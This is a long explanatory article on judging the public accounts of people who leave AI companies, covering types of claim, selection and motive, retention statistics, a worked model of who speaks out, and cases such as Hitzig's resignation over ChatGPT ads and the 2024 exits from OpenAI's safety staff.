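# How to weigh what departing AI staff say: selection, motives and partial views

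## What departing AI staff have said, and why the speaker matters

People who leave companies that develop AI sometimes explain in posts on X, newspaper essays, interviews and open letters why they left and what they think of their former employer's approach to safety. Any such statement is an *account*, and the person who gives it is a *speaker*. A *leaver* is anyone who has left, whether or not they speak, and a *stayer* still works at the company. By October 2026 such accounts were so familiar that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, opened his own essay by conceding that the genre had become "something of a cliché" (the line appears in Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*).

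Readers can over-credit an account, giving it more weight than its evidence supports, often because the speaker was senior or sounded frightened. They can also under-credit it, giving it too little weight, often by attributing all of it to disgruntlement. Both mistakes treat the account as a single thing to accept or reject, but most accounts contain several claims.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

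Much of the argument is about whether companies keep their own promises. A *safety framework* is a developer's published commitments on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a weapon, and on what it will do when those capabilities appear. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its Preparedness Framework. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* describes it as the document that sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy.

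US law does little to enforce these commitments. CNN's reporters wrote in September 2026 that US AI companies are "more or less responsible for policing themselves", in a story KSL republished as *Gambling with our lives*. California, Illinois and New York have passed their own frontier AI laws. But in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin described a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would cancel most of those laws and stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

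The company writes the framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a result crosses a threshold. It can also rewrite the framework. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, points to Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. Outsiders can find a change like that by comparing two versions of a document, but they can't see when a team cuts a test short before a launch or a manager reads a warning and sets it aside.

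Staff see security problems that the public may not hear about until years later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter who said employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some details of those warnings came out only after the company found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room in October 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security program was working.

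Independent inspectors could in time reduce this dependence. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will work inside the company with access to some of its internal resources. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined. That disclosure has some value, but what staff know from working there will still reach the public largely through people who leave or through leaks.

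### The best-known accounts since 2020

NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) and CNN cover several of these between them.

- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models; Google said she had resigned.
- **June 2022:** Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient; Google dismissed him the following month.
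- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began to warn of existential risks from AI.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike, co-head of an OpenAI team working on the control of future superhuman systems, left, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- **June 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, joined other current and former staff in accusing it of a reckless race.
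- **September 2025:** Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI with a message to colleagues, which *Wired* later reported, that its economic research was drifting towards advocacy.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".
- **February 2026:** Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.
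- **July 2026:** Alex Turner announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".
- **October 2026:** Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that he had quit OpenAI because its culture was broken.
- **October 2026:** Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company fired them from their safety jobs.
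- **November 2026:** Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, wrote that he had lost confidence that the world was better off for the company's existence.

Departing AI staff differ in nearly everything that would help a reader judge them: their rank, their field, how they left, and whether their complaint is about a contract, a business model or human survival.

### Four kinds of claim

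Most accounts mix four kinds of claim, sometimes within a paragraph. An *observation* is something the speaker witnessed, such as a document, a meeting, a test result or an instruction. A *second-hand claim* is something the speaker heard from others or read. A *prediction* is about what the company or the technology will do later. A *verdict* is a judgement that some conduct is irresponsible, dishonest or good enough.

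Each kind of statement needs a different check. Other witnesses or records can confirm or refute an observation. A second-hand claim is only as reliable as its original source, and the seniority of the person repeating it adds little. Readers can check a prediction against later events if it was specific enough to be proved wrong. They can't check a verdict this way, because two people can agree on every fact about a launch and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But a verdict can rest on better or worse facts, so it is worth asking which observations support it.

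Hitzig's essay is good to practise on because it contains all four kinds, most of them carefully stated. She had spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on Monday 9 February 2026, and two days later *The New York Times* ran her guest essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises the essay and her remedies at length. She worries that advertising will now draw on what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they took it to have "no ulterior agenda". She doesn't object to advertising as such, since models are expensive to run.

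Hitzig's plainest observations are about what her job was, how long she held it, and her leaving on the day the ad test began, which Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift* reports. She also wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. This is an impression, though presumably one based on some observations, and an outsider would need something like a closed project or a refused proposal to check it. It is consistent with a report in the same week by the news site Platformer that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said that the work was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. But that was one team, and a company might also close a team because its work was finished.

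Hitzig's comparison with Facebook is second-hand and doesn't depend on her having worked at OpenAI. Facebook told its early users that they would control their data and vote on policies, and she cites the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of what happened to its privacy promises. Even a reader who distrusts her completely can look this up.

Another claim shows how easily a summary blurs the kinds. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarizes Hitzig's essay by stating flatly that OpenAI is already optimizing for user engagement and making the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings, which sounds like something a witness saw. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* uses softer wording, reporting her warning that the company *may* already be backing away from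 earlier principles. The first detail lost in a paraphrase is whether the speaker saw something, read it or suspects it, so the sorting should use the speaker's own words wherever possible.

Her central claim is a prediction. She expects the first version of the ads will "probably follow" the principles OpenAI had published, but fears that later versions won't, because the company is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She has "deep reservations" about the strategy and no longer trusts OpenAI to keep its promises. She therefore proposes that the company fund free use with money from its other customers, accept binding outside oversight, or put users' data under a trust with a legal duty to them.

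In GMX's *Anthropic AI researcher quits to write poetry*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's mission is for AI to benefit everyone, and that it sells advertising to serve that mission and make AI accessible to more people. The spokesperson was repeating, almost word for word, principles that OpenAI had published in January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The same document contains promises that bear more closely on Hitzig's fear: ads do not influence answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, and the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The spokesperson described the company's purpose but did not dispute any fact in Hitzig's essay or address her prediction. The two sides hardly disagree about the present, because Hitzig grants that the first ads will probably comply with OpenAI's principles. They disagree about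 how long the company will keep its promises when breaking them would be profitable.

Later evidence does little to settle whether Hitzig was right. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", said few users dismissed the ads, and announced plans to extend the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But Hitzig feared manipulation "in ways we don't have the tools to understand", and users who didn't notice an ad steering them would report no loss of trust. The figures also describe an early version, which she expected to be fine. A better test would compare OpenAI's later advertising rules with the January text to see which promises remain. Even that would miss a quiet change in how engineers tune the answers, which the public would again need an insider to reveal.

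### Selection, motive and vantage point

An account can mislead even when the speaker is honest. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the people heard from differ systematically from the rest. *Motive* covers *grievance*, a personal complaint against the employer over something like a firing or a lost dispute, and *interest*, something the speaker, or their new employer or funder, stands to gain if people believe the account. A *vantage point* is what the speaker could observe, given their role, team, length of service and access to documents and meetings.

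Selection has almost no effect on the reliability of a single observation. If a departing employee saw a memo, the memo exists no matter how many colleagues kept quiet. Selection misleads readers when they infer what staff in general believe from the number of alarmed accounts, because people who were content when they left have little reason to write an essay about it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* estimated that most OpenAI employees still seemed content when a group of insiders went public in June 2024. Seeming content is weak evidence too, and current staff do sometimes speak out, as when some at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning.

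Motive affects verdicts most, especially verdicts on character. The letter by Korbak and colleagues contains both observations and verdicts. OpenAI said that it had parted with three people for violating its policies on sensitive information, so the writers had an obvious grievance and reputations to defend. They wrote that Jasmine Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, that the IT department had failed to act, and that she reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. This account is self-serving, but it can be checked against OpenAI's support tickets and message logs. They also wrote that the firings were chilling the company's open culture. This may well be true, but it rests on an overall impression, and people who have just lost their jobs are more likely than most to see their dismissal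 as a sign of general decline. Grievance can still affect which observations a speaker chooses to mention.

A departing employee's criticism can serve a rival's interest without serving the employee's own. In the week of Hitzig's essay, Anthropic, a rival of her former employer, was running Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in AI chatbots. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from her argument, but that alone doesn't show that she did.

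Hitzig's work on pricing would have put her closer to commercial reasoning than most safety researchers get, but no employee in February 2026 could observe the ads of 2028. Her forecast is mostly an argument from incentives, which an outsider can weigh using public facts. For example, Altman called advertising combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) sets that remark beside his company's later change of course. Who is speaking therefore matters rather little for the forecast, but a great deal for her "stopped asking" claim.

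Leavers also keep learning after they go, which makes it harder to tell what their views are based on. Zarkesh spent three months in what he describes as hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and was surprised by how much his views changed. His judgement of Anthropic is therefore partly an insider's and partly a well-connected outsider's, and readers have to ask which kind of knowledge each claim rests on. He also says he did not grasp the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. If he is right about that, stayers who vouch for the company need the same scrutiny as leavers who criticise it, and so does a spokesperson, whose job is to defend it.

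## Establish who left and where they went

People leave AI companies every week for the same reasons they leave any job, so one resignation means little unless we know how many people would have left anyway. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If a tenth of them leave each year, which is roughly what the best retention data imply, about two people leave every working day. A departure means more when several people leave the same team at once, or when a better offer wouldn't explain where they went.

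### What career profiles show

The retention figures that most press reports quote come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that publishes a yearly study of hiring in technology. For each company, it calculated the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

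These retention figures rest on public LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own employers and dates. SignalFire warns that the entries may be inaccurate or incomplete. They can also be out of date. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* names two engineers who reportedly went from Anthropic to Meta in 2025, and neither had updated his profile. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses that keep them on full pay without work for six to twelve months (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). A researcher who has in effect left may therefore still appear as staff. Employment dates also don't show whether someone resigned or was fired. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

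SignalFire manages about $3 billion, invests in young AI companies and uses the database behind its study to help them recruit. The study is partly an advertisement for that database, so the firm has a reason to publish a striking league table. It has no obvious reason to put Anthropic at the top, since the notable investments it lists include none of the labs.

Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean anything. TechRepublic gives the hiring window behind the 80% as 2021 to early 2023, and Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts Anthropic's entire staff at 85 at the start of 2023, so a lead of two percentage points amounts to fewer than two people. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance. The 8-to-1 ratio of moves between those two companies needs a correction for company size, and SignalFire doesn't say whether it made one.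 By late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. If the ratio is a simple count of people, an OpenAI engineer was only about three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI.

### The picture in 2026

Those figures describe people hired before most of today's staff arrived. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer data from Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers, executives or non-technical staff. This group is closer to the people readers usually want to know about, although it probably excludes most policy and governance staff, who have given some of the best-known accounts.

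Zeki's main measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

This ratio depends on hiring as well as exits, so it doesn't measure how many people are unhappy enough to go. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, the one that hires the equivalent of 20% has a ratio of 2, and the one that hires 220% has a ratio of 22. Calculating an exit rate also requires the company's growth rate. Growth equals hires minus exits, so exits as a share of starting headcount equal the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio. Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, which gives exits of about 21% a year at OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7) and 7% at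 Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21). These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they are fairly close to the 18% and 11% a year that SignalFire's retention figures imply.

Another set of SignalFire figures fits much less well. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times faster than it was losing them, against 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Combined with Zeki's growth rate, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost the equivalent of nine-tenths of its starting engineers in a year, which is incompatible with 80% retention over two years. SignalFire and Zeki must be counting different things. Both put the companies in the same order, which is safer to rely on than any single ratio.

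Team-level figures need the same care. Among people who left DeepMind in the past year, 19.2% specialised in large language models and multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reports this as a net loss, but DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left. At that rate, for every 100 people who left, including about 19 of these specialists, 200 joined, including about 31. On those numbers DeepMind gained specialists, though their share of the staff shrank.

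### Prominent moves with no safety complaint

Of the people who left DeepMind in those twelve months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Moving to a rival lab is the usual way to leave, so the move by itself is weak evidence of what someone thinks of the lab they left.

The best-known exits of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. In June Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes both as straightforward defections from one lab to another. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to start a company. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines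 Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused job. A report that she was rejoining OpenAI followed days later, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Neither Axios nor Nolan reports a safety complaint from any of them.

Money explains part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares ahead of a stock market listing, and some researchers worry that their skills will be worth less once AI systems do more of the research. Axios also lists access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds as reasons to move. The five current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned aggressive poaching, sinking morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were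 asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. Readers who assume that every unhappy researcher is unhappy about safety would misread these complaints about the company's direction.

A leaver who gives no safety reason may still have one. Axios reports that top researchers consider, among other things, whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. Someone moving between two employers in a small industry has little to gain by announcing that this concern decided the move. So these moves can't show that the leavers were content with safety at their old labs. They do show that senior exits are common enough, and have enough ordinary explanations, that a reader shouldn't count one as a warning until the leaver raises a safety concern.

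Knowing where someone went is more useful when they have complained about their old employer, because a reader can check whether the move fits the complaint. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities in 2024 and then joined Anthropic. His move fits a belief that OpenAI in particular was handling safety badly much better than it fits a belief that no company should be building advanced AI.

### The exits from OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

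Exits concentrated in one team are harder to attribute to the job market. The best-known case comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety, which means keeping a future system with broadly human abilities from causing a catastrophe. He said only about 16 were left, a loss of about 47%.

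Goldman gives no list or method behind the two totals, so they appear to be an insider's estimate. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months when he gave it and still had friends doing safety work at the company, so he presumably knew of the later exits second-hand. He also decided who counted as AGI safety staff. OpenAI had dissolved Leike's superalignment team, and some of its members had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Counting those people as lost would inflate the figure.

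Much of the count can be checked, though. Goldman names eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left after Leike and his co-head, Ilya Sutskever. If the total includes all ten, only about four are unnamed. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "proud of our track record" on capable and safe systems, believed in its scientific approach to risk and welcomed rigorous debate, but Goldman reports no competing figure from the spokesperson. OpenAI had the staff records and could easily have corrected a bad error, although its not doing so doesn't confirm Kokotajlo's figure.

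His explanation for the exits is weaker than his count of them. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. But he said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. At least one person who left partly contradicted him. When Schulman moved to Anthropic that August, he wrote on X that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, making AI systems do what people intend, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

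### How many exits to expect from a team of 30

The ideal comparison would be with OpenAI's other researchers of similar seniority and length of service over the same months. The company and period need to match because Sam Altman's firing and return in November 2023 may have increased departures across the company. OpenAI could calculate this group's departure rate from its own records, but there seems to be no public figure, so readers have to make do with a company-wide rate.

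SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 67% is the natural one to use. Kokotajlo described a steady exodus during 2024, and Goldman's article appeared in late August, so the period is about eight months, a third of SignalFire's two years. If people leave at a constant rate, 87.5% would remain after eight months (the cube root of 0.67 is 0.875), and one in eight would have left. A team of 30 would have lost a little under four people.

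Other rates give similar answers. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%, presumably per year.

| Rate applied to a team of 30 | Share leaving in eight months | Expected exits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at 12 large technology companies | 6% | about 2 |
| Anthropic, all staff | 7% | about 2 |
| OpenAI, all staff | 12.5% | about 4 |
| Meta, all staff | 14% | about 4 |
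| Kokotajlo's count | 47% | about 14 |

Ordinary turnover doesn't explain these departures, even allowing for large errors in the figures. If Kokotajlo had overstated the losses by four people, the remaining ten exits would still be more than twice the expected number. At OpenAI's ordinary rate, a team of 30 would lose only about ten people even over two full years.

It would be a mistake to turn the gap into a probability, because one departure often sets off others. The chance of 14 or more exits in eight months would be about 1 in 200,000 only if each of the 30 had decided alone. The case also wasn't picked at random, since the AI companies have a great many teams and reporters write about the ones that empty out.

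The length of the period counted matters just as much. The AlphaFold2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind, according to Zeki. That 45% is almost the same proportion as in Kokotajlo's count, and Nolan describes the losses as heavy. But the paper came out in 2021, and at the rate implied by SignalFire's 78% two-year retention for DeepMind, about 13 of the 29 would have left over five years anyway. By contrast, Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and 11 had left by mid-2025, TechRepublic reported. At Meta's company-wide rate, about six would have left. So a team that doesn't work on safety can also lose far more people than expected.

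The gap can't show why people left. A reorganisation can produce a cluster of departures, because people whose team has disappeared have to choose between a new job inside the company and one outside. Poaching can also produce one. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up. People who have discussed the same worries about the company for years may also decide to leave within months of each other.

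Dates and destinations help to separate these causes. Exits that begin only after a team closes point to the reorganisation, and exits to a single employer point to poaching. A shared view becomes more likely if people were objecting before either happened and then left for different places. At OpenAI the causes overlap. Leike resigned with a public complaint about safety before the company dissolved his team, so the reorganisation can't have been the original cause for him, though it might have been for the people who left after him. Kokotajlo's count adds weight to Leike's complaint by showing that his exit was not isolated, but it doesn't show that the others who left would confirm what he said.

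### Who joins a safety team in the first place

A further difficulty is that members of a safety team may have held their shared views before they were hired. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that, in organisations generally, people apply where they seem to suit, organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, the people who remain become more alike over time and shape the organisation's character more than its formal structure does.

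AI companies illustrate the first two steps. Since its founding, OpenAI has employed researchers to prevent a future system from causing a catastrophe, and few people would apply for such a job if they thought the danger was imaginary. Former OpenAI employees, reportedly worried that the company was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards, founded Anthropic, which still tries to hire people who believe in its mission. It has asked candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

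This limits what readers can learn from a leaver's general alarm. Suppose nine in ten members of a safety team already believed on their first day that advanced AI could kill a great many people. If nine in ten leavers say the same on their last day, readers learn what kind of people take these jobs but nothing about the company. Critics of the safety community can go further and argue that safety staff were mistaken when they joined and still mistaken when they left. Goldman cites the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought the community's concern with threats to humanity was overblown.

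But holding a belief before joining doesn't make it false, nor does it invalidate what the person observed after they joined. Someone hired to look for a particular danger may be the first to recognise it.

In Schneider's model, people leave when they don't fit. Someone who fitted well at first can stop fitting because the organisation has changed, so a departure can be evidence of that change. The DeepMind engineer's complaint about being asked to build products follows this pattern, as does Kokotajlo's. He told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", the year he joined. As he described the plan, companies would test for long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and lawmakers would then use the results as a template for regulation. He may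 well have been alarmed about AGI before he joined, but his claim that OpenAI changed course is about the company. Readers can test it by comparing what OpenAI said about regulation in 2022 with what it said about the bill in 2024.

It helps to find out what any speaker from a safety team believed before they joined, using old blog posts, papers or interviews. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic, for example, means more if it differs from what he thought before he joined a lab. If a speaker was already predicting catastrophe, repeating the prediction in a resignation letter adds little. If they arrived trusting the company and left distrusting it, something changed their mind, and the account should include the reason.

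## Allow for those who left quietly and those who stayed

Most people who leave an AI company never publish anything about it, and neither do most of those who stay. Readers tend to take this silence as a sign of contentment if they trust the company and of fear if they distrust it.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice these people face in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation who think it is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and push for changes, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to try to fix things from inside. Someone who resigns and then publishes an account exits first and uses voice afterwards. Hirschman saw that this makes sense when leaving doesn't free a person from the harm. An engineer who quits because AI might cause a catastrophe,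 for example, would still be exposed to it. Even so, most people who leave don't go on to use voice.

### Why people keep quiet

Many leavers have signed contracts that limit what they can say. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some also feared retaliation.

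Shares add to the pressure. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. Someone who resigns normally gives up any unvested shares, which is a reason to stay. AI News (2024) cited reports that OpenAI had also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested shares. The company told former staff in May 2024 that it would not enforce the clauses. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, so the critics who spoke before then were willing to take that risk.

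The fullest list of reasons for silence concerns people who still work at the companies. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, considered what would happen if an outside reviewer came in to check whether a company was keeping to its safety framework. They expected some employees to withhold or alter what they told the reviewer, for three kinds of reason:

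- **Psychological:** employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or believe that speaking up won't change anything.
- **Organisational:** they may want to protect their high pay, or belong to a group that has tacitly agreed to keep quiet. One study that the authors cite found that groups can act dishonestly when their members share a reward, and a model launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward.
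- **Legal:** they may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also help someone sue it for negligence.

Homewood and colleagues took most of this from research on auditing and workplaces in other industries, so it shows what could silence AI staff but not how often that happens. Leaving removes only some of the reasons to stay silent. Someone who leaves no longer has a manager to fear, but the confidentiality agreement usually still applies, and anyone who keeps their shares still gains when the company does well.

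Speaking out could also keep someone from getting their next job, because a handful of companies employ most of the people who do this work. The evidence is mixed. Five former OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter by name. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list of signatories to a later letter, copied from the campaign's website, and two of the same names, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, appear there among Anthropic's staff. Presumably they are the same people, in which case criticising OpenAI did not shut them out of the industry. But they went to a rival of the company they had criticised, and nobody can count the people who kept quiet because they expected employers to treat them worse.

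Many other people who leave have nothing to report. A recruiter may never have seen a safety test, and a researcher who saw dozens may think the company handled them well.

Contracts can affect what former employees say as well as whether they speak. A confidentiality agreement can stop a former employee from describing an internal test result, but it hardly stops them from writing that the industry is moving too fast. They can therefore express general alarm more easily than they can give details. When an account is vague, the speaker may know nothing specific or may not be free to share it, and a reader shouldn't assume either without some sign of which is true.

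### How silence changes the mix of voices

A little algebra shows how far selection can distort the picture. Let p be the share of leavers who are concerned about how their company handles safety. A *speaking rate* is the share of leavers with a given view who say so publicly. Call it s1 for concerned leavers and s2 for unconcerned ones. If N people leave, N × p of them are concerned, and N × p × s1 of those speak. Of the N × (1 − p) who are unconcerned, N × (1 − p) × s2 speak. Dividing the concerned speakers by all the speakers cancels N:

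concerned share of speakers = (p × s1) / (p × s1 + (1 − p) × s2)

Suppose that 300 people leave a company and 60 of them (20%) have concerns. If a quarter of those 60 speak publicly, there are 15 critics. If only 2% of the other 240 speak, that adds about five people. The public then hears from about 20 former employees, and about three-quarters of them are critical, even though 80% of those who left had no concerns.

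Now suppose that fear of losing their shares cuts the speaking rate of concerned leavers to 2%, with no change in what anyone believes.

| Speaking rate of concerned leavers | Concerned speakers | Unconcerned speakers | Concerned share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | about 5 | 76% |
| 10% | 6 | about 5 | 56% |
| 2% | about 1 | about 5 | 20% |

In the bottom row, the speakers are representative, since 20% of speakers and 20% of leavers are concerned. But a reader would hear from only one critic and would probably take him for a crank, even though 59 other leavers agreed with him. In the top row, the share of speakers who are concerned is almost four times the share of leavers who are, yet the number of critics is only a quarter of the number of concerned leavers, because the other 45 said nothing. "Most of those who speak are alarmed" and "only a handful have complained" can both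 be true of the same company, and a reader can't work out from either how many leavers were concerned.

It is harder to work backwards from speakers to leavers. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the odds that a leaver is concerned by s1/s2, the ratio of speaking rates, to give the odds that a speaker is concerned. In the first case, the odds among leavers are 1 to 4 and the ratio is 12.5, so the odds among speakers are about 3 to 1, or 76%. A reader who knows only that 76% of speakers are concerned has to divide those odds by s1/s2, which nobody has measured. The share of leavers who are concerned would be 76% if both groups were equally likely to speak, but about 6% if concerned leavers were 50 times likelier to.

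Counting public critics gives only the product of p, the share of leavers who were concerned, and s1, the share of concerned leavers who spoke publicly. Anthropic probably lost a few hundred people over the past year, and three of them, Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh, gave widely noticed accounts that were alarmed or critical. If 300 people left, that is 1%, which is consistent with very different levels of concern. One leaver in 50 might have been concerned, with half of them speaking, or half might have been concerned, with one in 50 of them speaking.

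Journalists change the speaking rates too, because an account only counts for a reader if it reaches them. A newspaper will report a resignation over human extinction but not a post thanking colleagues for three good years. That lowers s2 for anyone who relies on the news, and people who want to correct for it have to look for accounts from those who were content.

### Leavers who spoke well of their employer, or evenly

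Geoffrey Hinton is probably the most famous leaver. He left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could discuss the risks of AI more openly, as Fortune (2023) reported. When *The New York Times* broke the story, he wrote on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly", though readers often misremember him as a critic of the company. A year later he endorsed *A Right to Warn*.

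Hinton's case shows that p depends on what the concern is about. He was deeply concerned about AI but, by his own account, not about Google's conduct. He would therefore count as a "worried leaver" but not as a leaver who thought his employer was reckless. News reports often merge the two groups. His praise for Google deserves some weight because he no longer worked there and was already saying things that were awkward for the whole industry, but it was a broad verdict on a company of well over 100,000 people.

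Calvin French-Owen is a better guide to what an ordinary leaver sounds like. He worked as an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped to build Codex, its coding agent. In July 2025 he published a long blog post, "Reflections on OpenAI", in which he wrote that there was no "personal drama" behind his decision to leave and that he was "craving a fresh start" (Entrepreneur, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, 2025). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) admired the detail and wrote that the post described things about OpenAI's internal culture he had not seen described anywhere else. French-Owen compared the early company to Los Alamos, a group of scientists who then happened to produce a hugely popular consumer app.

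A balanced account can still reach the public as a complaint. Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things* noted the lack of personal drama in French-Owen's post but presented it as a picture of "corporate bedlam". That description had some basis, since he described extraordinarily fast growth and a seven-week sprint to build Codex. But someone who read only the headline would have taken him for a critic. Accounts like his are useful partly because the writer wasn't trying to justify leaving, and a reader comparing several accounts of one company should make a point of including one.

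### Whether stayers hold the same views

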